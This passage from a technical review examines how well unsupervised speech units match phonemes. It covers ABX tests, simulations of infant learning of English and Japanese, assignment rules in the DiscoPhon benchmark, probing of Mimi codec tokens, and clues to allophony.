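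| Clean English audiobooks | Acoustic measurements | Network's vectors | 50 k-means units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABX error within speakers | 11.0% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| ABX error across speakers | 20.9% | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| Adjusted Rand index | | | 0.26 |
| Homogeneity | | | 0.52 |
| Completeness | | | 0.46 |

The network's vectors fail in only about one trial in 24 across speakers, but the units have a homogeneity of just 0.52, so knowing the unit leaves almost half of the uncertainty about the phone. Some of this gap comes from comparing vectors with units, because k-means discards information. It is fairer to compare the units' own scores in the last column, but the gap remains there, since the units still pass more than 93 percent of ABX trials. An excess of units can't explain the gap either, since there are only 50 units for 41 phones. Raising the number of units to 200 reduced the within-speaker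 ABX error slightly, from 7.1 to 6.7 percent on a mix of easy and hard recordings.

One explanation is that a standard ABX trial keeps the neighbouring sounds the same. Imagine a system that represents each vowel by a single number and produces these values for two recordings of each word:

| Word | Vowel | Values |
|---|---|---|
| beg | /ɛ/ | 1.0, 1.2 |
| bag | /æ/ | 2.0, 2.2 |
| set | /ɛ/ | 3.0, 3.2 |
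| sat | /æ/ | 4.0, 4.2 |

The ABX error is 0, because any "beg" is closer to the other "beg" than to a "bag", and the same goes for "set" and "sat". But k-means with two clusters would group "beg" with "bag" and "set" with "sat". The units would then reflect the consonants around the vowel and carry no information about the vowel. *MauBERT* (2025) describes a variant of the test in which the neighbouring sounds may differ between A, B and X. If the trials here drew on all four words, the error would be 50 percent, the same as chance. Real vectors are much less extreme, but they can score well on the standard test and still depend considerably on context.

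ABX trials also test only relative similarity. If two recordings of "beg" shared a unit in only four frames out of ten, the system would still pass if "beg" and "bag" shared a unit in three. The inconsistent frames would lower homogeneity and completeness but would not raise the ABX error.

### A simulation of infants learning English and Japanese

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants. At 6 to 8 months, American and Japanese infants are about equally good at telling English /r/ from /l/, as in "rock" and "lock". By 10 to 12 months, the American infants are better at it. Japanese has no such contrast, and Japanese adults often confuse the two sounds. The traditional explanation is that infants learn the phonetic categories of their own language by noticing where the sounds they hear cluster, which is called distributional learning, and that these categories then shape what they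 can tell apart. A phonetic category is a sound type about the length of a vowel or consonant. It can be narrower than a phoneme, so the two English versions of /t/ could count as two categories.

Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, simulated this process with the type of algorithm behind the winning entries for unit discovery in the 2015 and 2017 challenges. The algorithm takes 39 measurements of the sound spectrum every 10 milliseconds and fits a Gaussian mixture to them. This is a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre $\mu_k$, a shape $\Sigma_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the data. The algorithm itself settles how many clouds to use. Once trained, the model represents each frame $x_i$ by the probability that it came from each cloud:

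$$p_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a cloud at that point. The clouds are the learned units, but the ABX test compared the whole list of probabilities, so a frame could lie partly in several units at once.

They trained four models, one each on read English, read Japanese, spontaneous English and spontaneous Japanese. The read sets had about 19.5 hours of speech and the spontaneous sets about 9 hours. Within each style, they matched the English and Japanese recordings for total length, number of speakers, speakers' gender and speech per speaker. They then tested every model on new speakers from all four collections. They used recordings of adults made with good microphones because no recordings from infants' homes were good enough.

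The models reproduced the infant result. Those trained on English made far fewer errors telling English /r/ from /l/ than those trained on Japanese. The models trained on Japanese had no comparable deficit in telling /w/ from the first sound of "yet", which both languages distinguish, or in telling other English consonants apart on average. One hour of training speech was enough to produce a reliable difference on /r/ and /l/, and more speech widened it.

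Training on the matching language made 81.7 percent of 1,295 phonetic contrasts in the two languages easier for the model to tell apart. Matching the style of speech helped on only 60.1 percent, so the language effect is unlikely to come simply from similarities between training and test recordings.

### Were the units phonetic categories?

Schatz and colleagues tested whether the English models had acquired categories for /r/ and /l/, as these results alone might suggest. They used three conditions that any set of phonetic categories should meet. For comparison, they trained a phoneme recogniser on the same speech with transcripts.

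Schatz and colleagues first counted the units and found that the models had learned ten to twenty times as many as there are phonemes in the training language. A model could have more categories than phonemes if it learned allophones separately, but the researchers knew of no phonetic analysis in which either language has that many.

Next, they measured how long units stayed active, counting a unit as active while it had the highest probability. These periods lasted about a quarter as long as a phoneme on average. Phonemes in their test recordings of read speech averaged 92 milliseconds, so a typical unit was active for only two or three frames, which is shorter than any established linguistic unit.

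The last test measured invariance, meaning whether the same sound gets the same unit each time. It counted how many different units were most probable at the middle of a word's central phone across ten repetitions of the word. If the units were phoneme categories, the count should be one, at least when a single person repeats the word. To allow for alignment errors, the count could use any unit that was most probable within 46 milliseconds on either side, if that reduced the total. Even so, the models used about two units for ten repetitions by the same speaker and about three for ten different speakers.

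The phoneme recogniser reliably gave the ten repetitions from one speaker the same category, so faulty recordings can't explain the models' failure. It also reproduced the cross-language pattern on /r/ and /l/, with a larger gap between English and Japanese. In the ABX results alone, systems with and without phoneme categories therefore show a similar pattern and differ only in the size of the effect. Infants' scores are not precise enough to determine which size is right.

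The duration result is less surprising given that the mixture model treats frames as independent of each other, so nothing in its training favours units that last. Frame-by-frame clustering will also probably separate the silence in a /t/ from the burst that follows it. The tests rule out a match between single units and phonetic categories, but a category might still correspond to a group or sequence of units. The simulation does show that a learner can reproduce the infants' pattern of discrimination without any single unit for /r/ or /l/.

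Schatz and colleagues concentrated on one contrast in two languages, and they caution that this algorithm's failure to learn phonetic categories does not prove that infants can't learn them. Their preliminary evidence suggests that forcing the model to use fewer units would not be enough to produce such categories, but another algorithm might.

### Perceptual space learning

Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021), in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, propose that infants' discrimination changes because they learn a perceptual space, rather than learning categories first. Experience changes the distances between sounds in this space, so that some differences become more noticeable and others less so, without dividing it into categories. Principal component analysis is a simple example of how this could work. It finds the directions in which data vary most and discards the rest.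 Two sounds that differ only in a discarded direction end up at the same point, although the method has no categories. Under this account, children would learn categories later or more gradually, when they could use what they know about words. For example, knowing that "rock" and "lock" mean different things makes it easier to learn that /r/ and /l/ are different.

Some evidence supports the view that infants form phoneme categories early. In laboratory experiments, infants who hear sounds from two clusters along a scale tell the sounds apart better than infants who hear a single cluster, so they can track the statistics that category learning would need. Six-month-olds learning English, like adults, are worse at telling vowels apart near a typical "ee" than near an untypical one. In head-turning experiments, infants learn that a toy will light up if they turn towards a loudspeaker when the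 sound changes from one phoneme to another. They still respond correctly when new people produce the sounds, which suggests that they treat different people's versions of a phoneme as the same.

Feldman and colleagues think the infants may learn this during the experiment. At first, infants in these studies also turned their heads for changes in speaker or pitch, but they did so less as the rewards continued. Another common method plays one sound until the infant loses interest, then measures whether a new sound makes the infant look longer. To pass, an infant only has to notice that the new sound is unusual. Like the ABX test, this method measures discrimination and requires no categories.

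Their main argument separates three effects that psychologists often attribute to categories:

- Listeners who label sounds along a scale switch sharply from one label to the other.
- They discriminate best near that boundary. Swingley gives the classic example of "ba" and "pa", which differ in how soon the vocal folds start to vibrate after the lips open. Listeners switch at a delay of about 25 milliseconds, and how well they tell two sounds apart depends on whether the boundary lies between them and much less on the size of the difference.
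- They are more sensitive to some kinds of acoustic difference than to others.

If early categories caused all three effects, the effects should appear together. But the third changes a great deal in the first year, while labelling boundaries keep sharpening between about 3 and 7 years of age and sometimes later. Evidence on the second is mixed. A study of French infants found a change in the expected direction between 4 and 8 months, but a pooled analysis of studies of infants learning English found no sharpening of the peak for contrasts like "ba" and "pa". Other animals also have this peak, so it may come partly from hearing in general. Supporters of early categories would have to explain how categories too weak to sharpen the peak could still reshape the rest of an infant's perception.

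This makes perceptual space learning plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly observed it in infants, and that existing data do little to decide between the two accounts. Labelling tasks are hard to run with young children, so part of the late sharpening could reflect children getting better at the task. That can't explain all of it, because the timing varies with the sounds and acoustic cues tested.

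### Later simulations

Later models have also learned to tell speech sounds apart without starting from categories. *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* describes a model that learns by predicting raw speech and reproduces some patterns in how infants learn sounds and word forms. An analysis of its representations suggested that categories may emerge at the end of this learning.

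In *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants*, Poli, Schatz and colleagues tested more directly what ABX scores mean. They trained a contrastive predictive coding network on 500 hours of animal calls and everyday noises such as vehicles and rain, after filtering out human voices. The network then got 92.4 percent of within-speaker ABX trials right on English and Japanese speech. For English /r/ and /l/ alone, it was right 87.8 percent of the time on conversational speech and 93.9 percent on read speech. It can't have learned English phoneme categories without training on speech, so a score this high isn't evidence that a network has learned them.

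Fifty percent is also a poor baseline. The same type of network with random weights scored 62.3 percent before any training, and the simple acoustic measurements in van Niekerk and colleagues' test got 89 percent of within-speaker trials right on English audiobooks. Most phonemes sound different from each other, and almost any reasonable description of sound will preserve many of the differences. To show that a model has learned something about a language, researchers need to compare it with an untrained network, one trained on other sounds and one trained on another language. Schatz and colleagues made the last comparison.

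In the same experiments, the difference between two groups of infants at one age was easier to reproduce than how each group changes. As the Japanese model of Schatz and colleagues received more speech, it became better at telling English /r/ from /l/, whereas Japanese infants seem to become worse, though the decline was statistically significant in one infant study but not in another. The network trained first on noises neither improved nor declined when it was then trained on Japanese. Poli, Schatz and colleagues obtained a decline only when they trained a network on English first and then on Japanese.

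Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about categories in *The Richness of Experience* (2026). They recorded eight American children at home for most of their first 1,000 days and trained a separate model on the speech around each child, in the order the child heard it. They report that the models learned units corresponding to the phonemes of English. For the child they studied most closely, the model had learned 38 of 39 phonemes by about 15 months.

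The result depends on what counts as learning a phoneme. The model has 512 units, about 13 for each phoneme. Raviv and colleagues counted a phoneme as learned if at least 30 percent of its instances fell in units that were strongly associated with it. The speech was also easier than what the children heard, because the researchers synthesised it from transcripts, without the noise and echo of a real home. In a supplementary analysis, they found that each phoneme used several units and that phonemes could share units, although one or a few units became dominant over time. The study is good evidence that a child's everyday language contains enough information to learn units selective for phonemes. It is much weaker evidence that the model had one category per phoneme, and it does not conflict with the findings of Schatz and colleagues.

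### Discrimination and having a concept

A low ABX error shows that a representation preserves a difference between two sounds when the neighbouring sounds are the same. A system must preserve that difference to use the two categories reliably, but having a category involves much more. Someone who has the concept of /r/ can recognise a single /r/ without a second recording to compare it with, and can group it with /r/ sounds in other words. ABX trials require neither. The across-speaker condition comes closer to testing for a category because it varies the voice, and varying the neighbouring sounds as well would come closer still.

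A high error can also have more than one explanation, because the score depends on the choice of distance. Van Niekerk and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for information about speakers. After they standardised the network's vectors, a linear classifier could identify the speaker from a single frame only 14.8 percent of the time, down from 93.4 percent. A more flexible classifier was still right 89.0 percent of the time, so the information was there, but in a form the linear classifier could not use. Similarly, a model could encode the contrast between /r/ and /l/ but fail an ABX test on it because other differences dominate the distance.

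The hardest case is a system whose vectors would be easy to divide into phonemes but which has not divided them. A linear classifier trained with phone labels identified the phone in 77.0 percent of single frames from van Niekerk and colleagues' standardised vectors, compared with 48.5 percent from the 50 units. Schatz and colleagues reject the claim that infants in this position already have the categories implicitly, unless someone can show how later stages of learning would read the categories out and that infants actually do so. This strict standard seems right for features learned without labels, because the classifier got its 41 classes from the researchers, and many other sets of classes might have been just as easy to find in the same vectors.

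## What if units and phonemes do not line up one to one?

A system that sorts speech into units can divide it differently from a linguist. It may split one phoneme across several units, as k-means would if it separated two pronunciations of English /t/, or it may put several phonemes in one unit. Its units may also start and end at different times from the phonemes. Researchers' conclusion about whether the system has found the phonemes depends on how much regrouping they allow before they score it.

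Varadarajan, Khudanpur and Dupoux (2008), in *Unsupervised Learning of Acoustic Sub-word Units*, trained a hidden Markov model, a network of states with probabilities for moving between them, on unlabelled speech. They described the model as learning phonemes accurately, with states and short sequences of states as the learned units. Martin, Peperkamp and Dupoux (2013), in *Learning Phonemes With a Proto-Lexicon*, cited the same work as an example of units that do not match phonemes one to one. The states were good enough for speech recognition, but they encoded a very large number of events that depended on the neighbouring sounds. The two descriptions are compatible because the 2008 paper counts a sequence of states as a match for a phoneme, and the 2013 paper counts only a single state.

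### Two rules for assigning units to phonemes

*DiscoPhon*, the twelve-language benchmark by Poli and colleagues, scores systems under two rules. In the many-to-one track, a system has 256 units, several times the number of phonemes in any of the languages. Each unit $j$ gets the phoneme it coincides with most often:

$$A(j) = \arg\max_i \, p(i,j)$$

In the one-to-one track, a system has as many units as the language has phonemes, plus one for silence. Every unit must get a different phoneme. Such a pairing is a bijection, and the benchmark uses the one that labels the most frames correctly:

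$$A = \arg\max_{\text{bijections } B} \, \sum_j p(B(j), j)$$

Finding the best one-to-one matching between units and phonemes is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job so that the most work gets done. Standard software solves it exactly.

The two rules can give the same unit very different labels. Suppose a recording has 60 frames of /a/, 30 of /i/ and 10 of /s/, and a system divides them among three units:

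| Unit | /a/ | /i/ | /s/ | Majority label | One-to-one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | /a/ | /a/ |
| C2 | 25 | 5 | 0 | /a/ | /s/ |
| C3 | 0 | 25 | 10 | /i/ | /i/ |

Majority assignment labels 85 frames correctly, although the transcription contains no /s/. The best bijection labels only 60 correctly. It assigns C2 to /s/, even though C2 contains no /s/, because every other one-to-one pairing labels fewer frames correctly. Poli and colleagues explain their results the same way. Common sounds such as /a/, /i/ and silence each have several units, so a one-to-one rule assigns some of those units to phonemes they represent badly.

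HuBERT and SpidR were each trained on two collections of speech. VP-20 has 6,000 hours, divided equally among its languages, and MMS-ulab has 8,000 hours in 3,966 languages, half of which have less than ten minutes each. After the ten hours of further training in each language, the averages for the six test languages were:

| Model | Phone error rate, many-to-one | Phone error rate, one-to-one | R-value, many-to-one | R-value, one-to-one |
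|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT MMS-ulab | 113.55% | 192.01% | 15.01 | −35.34 |
| HuBERT VP-20 | 98.02% | 178.67% | 24.37 | −28.67 |
| SpidR MMS-ulab | 65.44% | 133.47% | 51.57 | 8.22 |
| SpidR VP-20 | 61.67% | 136.62% | 53.27 | 3.74 |

(The R-value measures how well the boundaries match, with 100 for a perfect result.)

An error rate can exceed 100 percent because a system can insert any number of extra phonemes. If a speaker says "beg" and the system produces /b/, /p/, /b/, /ɛ/, /æ/, /ɛ/, /ɡ/, the output contains all three phonemes in the right order but also four extra ones, so the error rate is four divided by three, or 133 percent.

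SpidR VP-20 had an error rate of 61.67 percent in the many-to-one track, and 69 percent of its errors were insertions. For every 100 true phonemes, it produced roughly 43 extra phonemes, got 17 wrong and missed two or three. It therefore got about 80 of the 100 right, even though its error rate was high. The ten hours of further training reduced the wrong phonemes from about 24 to 17 but did not reduce the insertions. Poli and colleagues think that smoothing the units over neighbouring frames could remove many of the insertions.

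The one-to-one rule probably adds insertions because no two units can share a label, so every change of unit within a phoneme shows up in the transcription. Suppose a long /a/ produces the units C1, C1, C2, C1. Under majority assignment, all four become /a/ and merge into a single phoneme. Under one-to-one assignment, they become /a/, /s/, /a/, which has two insertions.

Poli and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the one-to-one track to its assignment rule, not to its smaller number of units. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the rule. The tracks also differ in the number of units, and SpidR's units come from its own prediction layer in one track and from k-means in the other. Scoring the small set of units by majority assignment would separate these effects. The ten hours of further training lowered SpidR VP-20's many-to-one error from 64.48 to 61.67 percent but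 raised its one-to-one error from 120.03 to 136.62 percent.

Both rules use the answer key to label the units, and majority assignment also uses it to decide which of the 256 units belong together. A linguist working on an undocumented language would have no such key. A low many-to-one error shows that the units preserve the differences between phonemes, but someone still has to find the grouping. Poli and colleagues suggest building it automatically, by merging similar units step by step until the target number remains.

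### Why the number of units has to be fixed

Extra units can inflate the score under majority assignment, as they can with purity. Splitting a unit can never reduce the number of correctly labeled frames, and giving every frame its own unit would make the transcription perfect. *DiscoPhon* therefore requires 256 units in the many-to-one track, a number that Poli and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Another safeguard would be to choose the labels on one set of recordings and score them on another, since a unit that occurs only once can't help transcribe new recordings.

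A small dataset makes this problem worse because each unit occurs only a few times. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* is an example, and it studies Mimi, a neural audio codec (a network that compresses sound into tokens and rebuilds the sound from them). For every 80 milliseconds of sound, Mimi picks one of 2,048 tokens from each of eight lists, called codebooks. Its developers trained the first codebook to imitate WavLM, so that codebook is the most likely place to find phonetic information.

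Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet used two sentences that all 630 speakers in the TIMIT collection of American English read aloud: "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" and "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that." They kept only the recordings of the most common length, which left 58 speakers for "She had" and 55 for "Don't ask". They labelled each 80-millisecond token with the phoneme that took up most of it.

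Most tokens corresponded mainly to one phoneme, but each phoneme was typically split among several tokens. In "She had", the entropy of the phoneme given the token averaged 0.31 bits, and a token's most common phoneme accounted for about 89 percent of its occurrences. The entropy of the token given the phoneme averaged 2.58 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about six tokens ($2^{2.58} \approx 6$). The other sentence gave similar figures.

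PNMI was 0.84 for both sentences. To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the tokens among the frames 100 times and got an average of 0.22 for "She had" and 0.29 for "Don't ask". The real scores were 3.8 and 2.9 times as high, so chance alone can't explain them. The chance level is this high partly because the dataset is small, with only 2,436 frames for "She had".

The average entropy of 0.31 bits probably understates how much the tokens mix phonemes. A PNMI of 0.84 leaves 16 percent of the uncertainty about the phoneme, which would be about 0.7 bits per frame for some 25 phonemes. The lower figure makes sense if the average weights rare and common tokens equally, because a token that occurs only once has zero entropy whatever it represents.

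The study also compares Mimi's 0.84 with a published 0.43 for HuBERT, while noting that the datasets differ in size. The comparison favours Mimi in two ways, because the HuBERT figure comes from fewer units (500 rather than 2,048) and more data (the full TIMIT training set rather than 2,436 frames). Mimi's other seven codebooks scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and the study interprets this as a sign that phonetic information is present throughout. But it reports a shuffled baseline only for the first codebook. If a codebook assigned 2,436 frames randomly and evenly to 2,048 tokens, PNMI would be about 0.8. The later codebooks may well hold phonetic information, but we can't tell from these scores without a baseline for each codebook.

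### Allophones, context or too few sentences?

Saloev and colleagues then tested whether a phoneme has the same tokens in both sentences. For each of 15 shared phonemes, they compared its distribution over tokens in one sentence, $p$, with its distribution in the other, $q$. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from their average, $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_u p(u)\ln\frac{p(u)}{m(u)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_u q(u)\ln\frac{q(u)}{m(u)}$$

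The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for distributions with no token in common. The average was 0.61. Small samples from a single distribution can differ a little by chance, so the researchers ran a permutation test. They pooled a phoneme's tokens from both sentences, split them randomly into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculated the divergence. The average over a thousand repetitions was 0.14. The difference between sentences was statistically significant for 14 of the 15 phonemes, and /ɡ/ and /s/ had essentially no tokens in common.

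They interpret this as allophonic encoding, in which each token represents a phoneme as people pronounce it in a particular setting. The permutation test rules out random variation in which tokens appeared, but not the effect of having only two sentences, because the random regrouping uses the same few words. The only /ɡ/ in "She had" is in "greasy", before an /r/, and the only /ɡ/ in "Don't ask" is at the end of "rag". A difference between them could therefore come from position in the word, the neighbouring sounds or anything else that distinguishes these two words.

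Neighbouring sounds are the most likely explanation for most of the spread. Phonemes in these recordings last 74 to 82 milliseconds on average, with wide variation, so an 80-millisecond token will often include part of the next sound. The study's figures fit this explanation. The tokens for /k/ have an entropy of 1.28 bits in "She had", where /k/ occurs only in "dark", and 3.36 bits in "Don't ask", where it occurs in "ask", "carry" and "like". The same pattern holds for /l/, /t/ and the vowel of "had", but not for /r/, whose entropy is 3.0 bits in both sentences even though more words in "She had" contain it.

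The study could not check directly for allophones, because its labels come from a pronunciation dictionary that does not mark details such as aspiration. Differences between speakers probably add to the spread too. The choice of token at the same position varied by 3.79 bits across speakers saying "She had", although some of that variation comes from differences in timing.

Larger samples also show phonemes spread over several units. Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, used all 6,300 TIMIT recordings and two versions of the speech model wav2vec 2.0, one trained on English and the other on many languages. Each model has two codebooks of 320 units. A phoneme's distribution over the units had an average entropy of 3.97 bits in the English model and 3.52 bits in the multilingual one. (If the count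 includes one unit from each codebook for every frame, one bit of that is there by construction.)

In the English model, vowels were more spread out than consonants (4.28 bits compared with 3.78), and /v/ was more spread out than /f/ (4.40 compared with 3.41). This fits what phoneticians know, since vowels change a great deal with stress, accent and neighbouring sounds. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the spread reflects real variation in speech, but they did not control for its sources, so they can't separate the effects of speaker and context.

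*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) gives more direct evidence that context matters. It reports that a model's vector for a single frame also encodes the neighbouring phones, with the information for each position in a separate set of directions at right angles to the others. K-means adds up differences in all directions, so it may well put two examples of the same phoneme in different clusters if their neighbours differ. If the directions are as separate as the paper reports, researchers could try removing the ones for context before clustering.

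### One unit for several phonemes

Splitting a phoneme across several units loses no information about it, because a table that assigns each unit to a phoneme can recombine them, but no such table can separate two phonemes that share a unit. *Differentiable Allophone Graphs for Language-Universal Speech Recognition* (2021) describes the same asymmetry in a recogniser that learns phones through their links to the phonemes of several languages. When many phones belong to one phoneme, training on more languages can generally distinguish those phones. When one phone belongs to several phonemes, the recogniser confuses those phonemes unless it has some other way to tell them apart.

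Sometimes a unit shared by two phonemes describes the sound accurately. Many Americans pronounce the middle consonants of "latter" and "ladder" as the same quick tap of the tongue. A unit that contained only this tap would have low purity, since dictionary labels would call some of its frames /t/ and others /d/, but a phonetician would regard it as a valid phone. Listeners could tell which phoneme the speaker meant only from the rest of the word or sentence.

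Most sharing of units between phonemes can't be justified this way. Abdullah and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare phonemes' distributions over units. The closest pairs included /t/ and /d/, /p/ and /b/, and /k/ and /ɡ/, which differ mainly in voicing. Across all pairs, the divergence correlated with the number of phonetic features on which the two phonemes differ, at 0.63 in the English model and 0.61 in the multilingual one. The units therefore preserve a good deal of phonetic similarity. But each of these close pairs distinguishes many English words, so a unit that mixes the two phonemes loses a distinction that listeners need.

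Under majority assignment, a phoneme that is never the most common one in any unit drops out of the transcription, as /s/ did in the example above. If the phoneme is rare, its loss may have little effect on the average score, so it would help if researchers also reported how many phonemes have at least one unit assigned to them. In *DiscoPhon*, many substitutions replaced the true phoneme with a simple vowel, even when the true phoneme was a consonant such as a plosive or a fricative. This may be because vowels are frequent and long, so they tend to be the most common phonemes in mixed units.

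### Boundaries that disagree

Units and phonemes may also disagree about where one sound ends and the next begins. *DiscoPhon* measures this separately by ignoring the labels and comparing only the times at which they change. A boundary counts as correct if it falls within 20 milliseconds of a true one. One summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's boundaries that are correct) and recall (the share of true boundaries that it finds). The other is the R-value, which penalises extra boundaries more heavily. If $r$ is recall and $s$ is the number of boundaries found divided by the true number, minus one, then

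$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{(1-r)^2 + s^2} + \frac{|r - 1 - s|}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Suppose a recording has 100 true boundaries. A system that places 100 boundaries and gets 80 right has an F1 score of 0.80 and an R-value of 0.83. Another system places 250 and gets 90 right. Its F1 score is 0.51, but its R-value is −0.32 because it has cut the speech into more than twice as many pieces as it should have. *DiscoPhon* multiplies both scores by 100. In its many-to-one track, SpidR VP-20 and HuBERT MMS-ulab had close F1 scores, at 64 and 60, but their R-values were 53 and 15. HuBERT's main problem was therefore that it placed extra boundaries within phonemes.

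Wrong boundaries are harder to handle when the units are as long as words, because they change what each unit contains. Malan and colleagues give the example of a system that divides "cats eat" into "cat" and "seat". If a researcher labelled each piece with the word it overlaps most, the labels would be "cats" and "eat", and the mistake would not show. Labelling frame by frame would again favour long words. Malan and colleagues instead prefer transcribing the phonemes in each piece and comparing those sequences.

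The usual score is the normalised edit distance, which is the number of phonemes to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Cat" and "cats" differ by one phoneme out of four, so their distance is 0.25. The standard method averages this distance over every pair of pieces that share a cluster. Large clusters dominate the average because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pieces. A cluster of 4 pieces has 6 pairs, while a cluster of 10 has 45.

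Suppose a system has one cluster of 10 identical words and three clusters of 4 completely different words. More than half of the 22 pieces are in worthless clusters, but only 18 of the 63 pairs are, so the average distance is a respectable 0.29. Malan and colleagues propose weighting each cluster by its number of pieces $n_k$ instead. If $\bar{d}_k$ is the average distance between pairs in cluster $k$, the score is

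$$\text{weighted similarity} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k n_k \bar{d}_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The weighted distance in the example is 12 out of 22, or 0.55.

Malan and colleagues tested the two scores on two artificial vocabularies of about 8,372 clusters, made from real recordings of words. In the first, the five largest clusters were pure and the smaller ones more mixed. In the second, the large clusters were mixed and the small ones much purer. The standard score, expressed as a similarity, was 77 percent for the first vocabulary and 26 percent for the second. The weighted score was 46 percent for the first and 62 percent for the second. Malan and colleagues regard the two vocabularies as roughly equal in quality. A gap of 51 points is hard to defend when it comes largely from five clusters, though others might not consider the vocabularies equal.

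This score measures only whether a cluster's contents are alike, so an inverse score starts from the true words. Each occurrence of a word is represented by the sequence of clusters that covers it, and those sequences are compared in the same way. The harmonic mean of the weighted score and its inverse was about equal for the two artificial vocabularies.

Malan and colleagues also check the new scores against their four properties. Two are completeness and the rag-bag property. The third is homogeneity, which means that clusters with only one category score better. The fourth is the size property, which means that a few errors in a large category score better than many errors in small ones. The weighted score has homogeneity, and its inverse has completeness and the size property. Neither has the rag-bag property. No one yet knows whether the new scores predict how useful a vocabulary will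 be in practice.

One kind of splitting does not lower the inverse score. If a system always divides "the" into the same two clusters in the same order, every occurrence has the same sequence and the score is perfect. The same could be true of a /t/ that always consists of a unit for the silence followed by a unit for the burst. But a phoneme whose unit depends on its neighbours would score badly, even if the pattern were regular.

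### When is splitting harmless?

Splitting a phoneme between units is easier to accept if the split follows a rule that researchers can state, such as /t/ getting one unit at the start of a strong syllable and another after /s/. If nothing about the speech predicts which unit a /t/ will get, the split is arbitrary. Inverse purity and completeness can be equally low in both cases, so researchers need a separate test to distinguish them. The same question arises when a sparse autoencoder divides a concept among several latents.

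One way to test for a rule is to ask how much the context $C$ reduces the uncertainty about the unit $U$ when the phoneme $P$ is already known:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{H(U\mid P) - H(U \mid P, C)}{H(U\mid P)}$$

The context could be the neighbouring phonemes, stress or the position in the syllable. Suppose 60 frames of /t/ are in one unit and 40 in another, so the uncertainty about a frame's unit is 0.97 bits. If the larger unit contains exactly the aspirated frames, the rule for aspiration predicts the unit, and the share of uncertainty removed is 1. If aspirated and unaspirated frames are both split 60 to 40 between the units, the share is 0. Replacing the context with the speaker's identity would show how much of the splitting depends on the voice.

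The rule has to predict units in words that were not used to find it. With 40 phonemes, there are 1,600 possible pairs of neighbours, and many of them occur only once in a small dataset. A list of such cases would account for every split without being a rule. The two Mimi sentences therefore can't settle whether Mimi's tokens are allophones. A better dataset would have each phoneme in many contexts, and each context in many words.

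Labrak and colleagues provide some evidence that splitting is not haphazard. When they compared phonemes with 250 units, each phoneme had a more specific set of units and was not scattered among unrelated sounds. However, an arbitrary cut through a phoneme's cluster would look the same on their plot.

Without an answer key, it is also hard to know which units belong to the same phoneme. Linguists look for complementary distribution, meaning that two sounds never occur in the same context. In *The acquisition of allophonic rules* (2006), Peperkamp, Le Calvez and colleagues tested this clue on about 42,000 short French utterances addressed to children. They added nine allophones by rule to the 35 phonemes and had a program look for pairs of sounds with very different contexts. At one setting, it found seven of the nine true pairs, but it also flagged 129 pairs that were not allophones. For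 example, the semivowel in "pluie" (rain) comes before vowels and the vowel in "peur" (fear) comes before consonants, but they belong to different phonemes.

Peperkamp and colleagues removed all the false alarms with two phonetic conditions. No other sound could lie between the two members of a pair in articulation, and the rarer member had to resemble its context more than the common one did. The program still found the same seven pairs. A regular pattern of contexts is therefore poor evidence on its own that two units belong together, but much better evidence when the units also sound alike and the difference between them makes phonetic sense.

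The clue also weakens as the number of units grows. Martin and colleagues used artificial rules to give each phoneme in a 7.5-million-word collection of spoken Japanese between 2 and 43 variants, depending on the next sound. They then measured how often a true pair of variants had more sharply separated contexts than an unrelated pair, where chance is 50 percent. This happened 85 percent of the time with 79 distinct sounds, 63 percent with about 269 and 55 percent with about 737. When every sound occurs in only a few contexts, most pairs of sounds, related or not, never share one. Sets of 256 or 500 learned units fall well within the range where the clue is weak.

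Words provide a better clue than context to which sounds are variants of one phoneme. If the final sound of "cat" depends on the next word, "cat" will appear in several forms that differ only at the end, which suggests that those final sounds are variants of one phoneme. *Combining Indicators of Allophony* (Boruta, 2011) compared both kinds of clue on English speech to children, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect and 0 is random. With nine variants per phoneme, clues from context scored below 0.02, while a count of such word pairs, weighted by word length, scored 0.56. This count wrongly joined 0.4 percent of the sound pairs from different phonemes and missed 53 percent of the pairs from the same phoneme. Both studies used symbols and rules without exceptions, so the clues would probably work less well on learned units, which are noisier.

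Splitting a phoneme into several units can make words harder to find, even when the split is perfectly regular. Speech recognisers often benefit from splitting, and Martin and colleagues report that good ones use between 50 and 300 context-dependent variants of each phoneme. These systems have a table that lists which variants belong to the same phoneme. A word-finding program without such a table treats each variant as a separate symbol, so one word can have many spellings. Martin and colleagues cite an experiment in which two word-finding programs received speech with an average of 20 regular variants per phoneme. Both did worse than a program that placed word boundaries at random.

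## Is the phoneme inventory itself a reliable answer key?

Every score described so far counts any disagreement with the phoneme labels as an error by the system. But linguists often disagree about which phonemes a language has, and aligning the labels with a recording introduces more errors. A low score can therefore result from problems with the labels as well as with the learned units.

### Chao's argument

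Yuen Ren Chao (1934), in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems*, argued that a language can have several valid phonemic analyses, with no single best one. An analysis that suits one purpose may not suit another.

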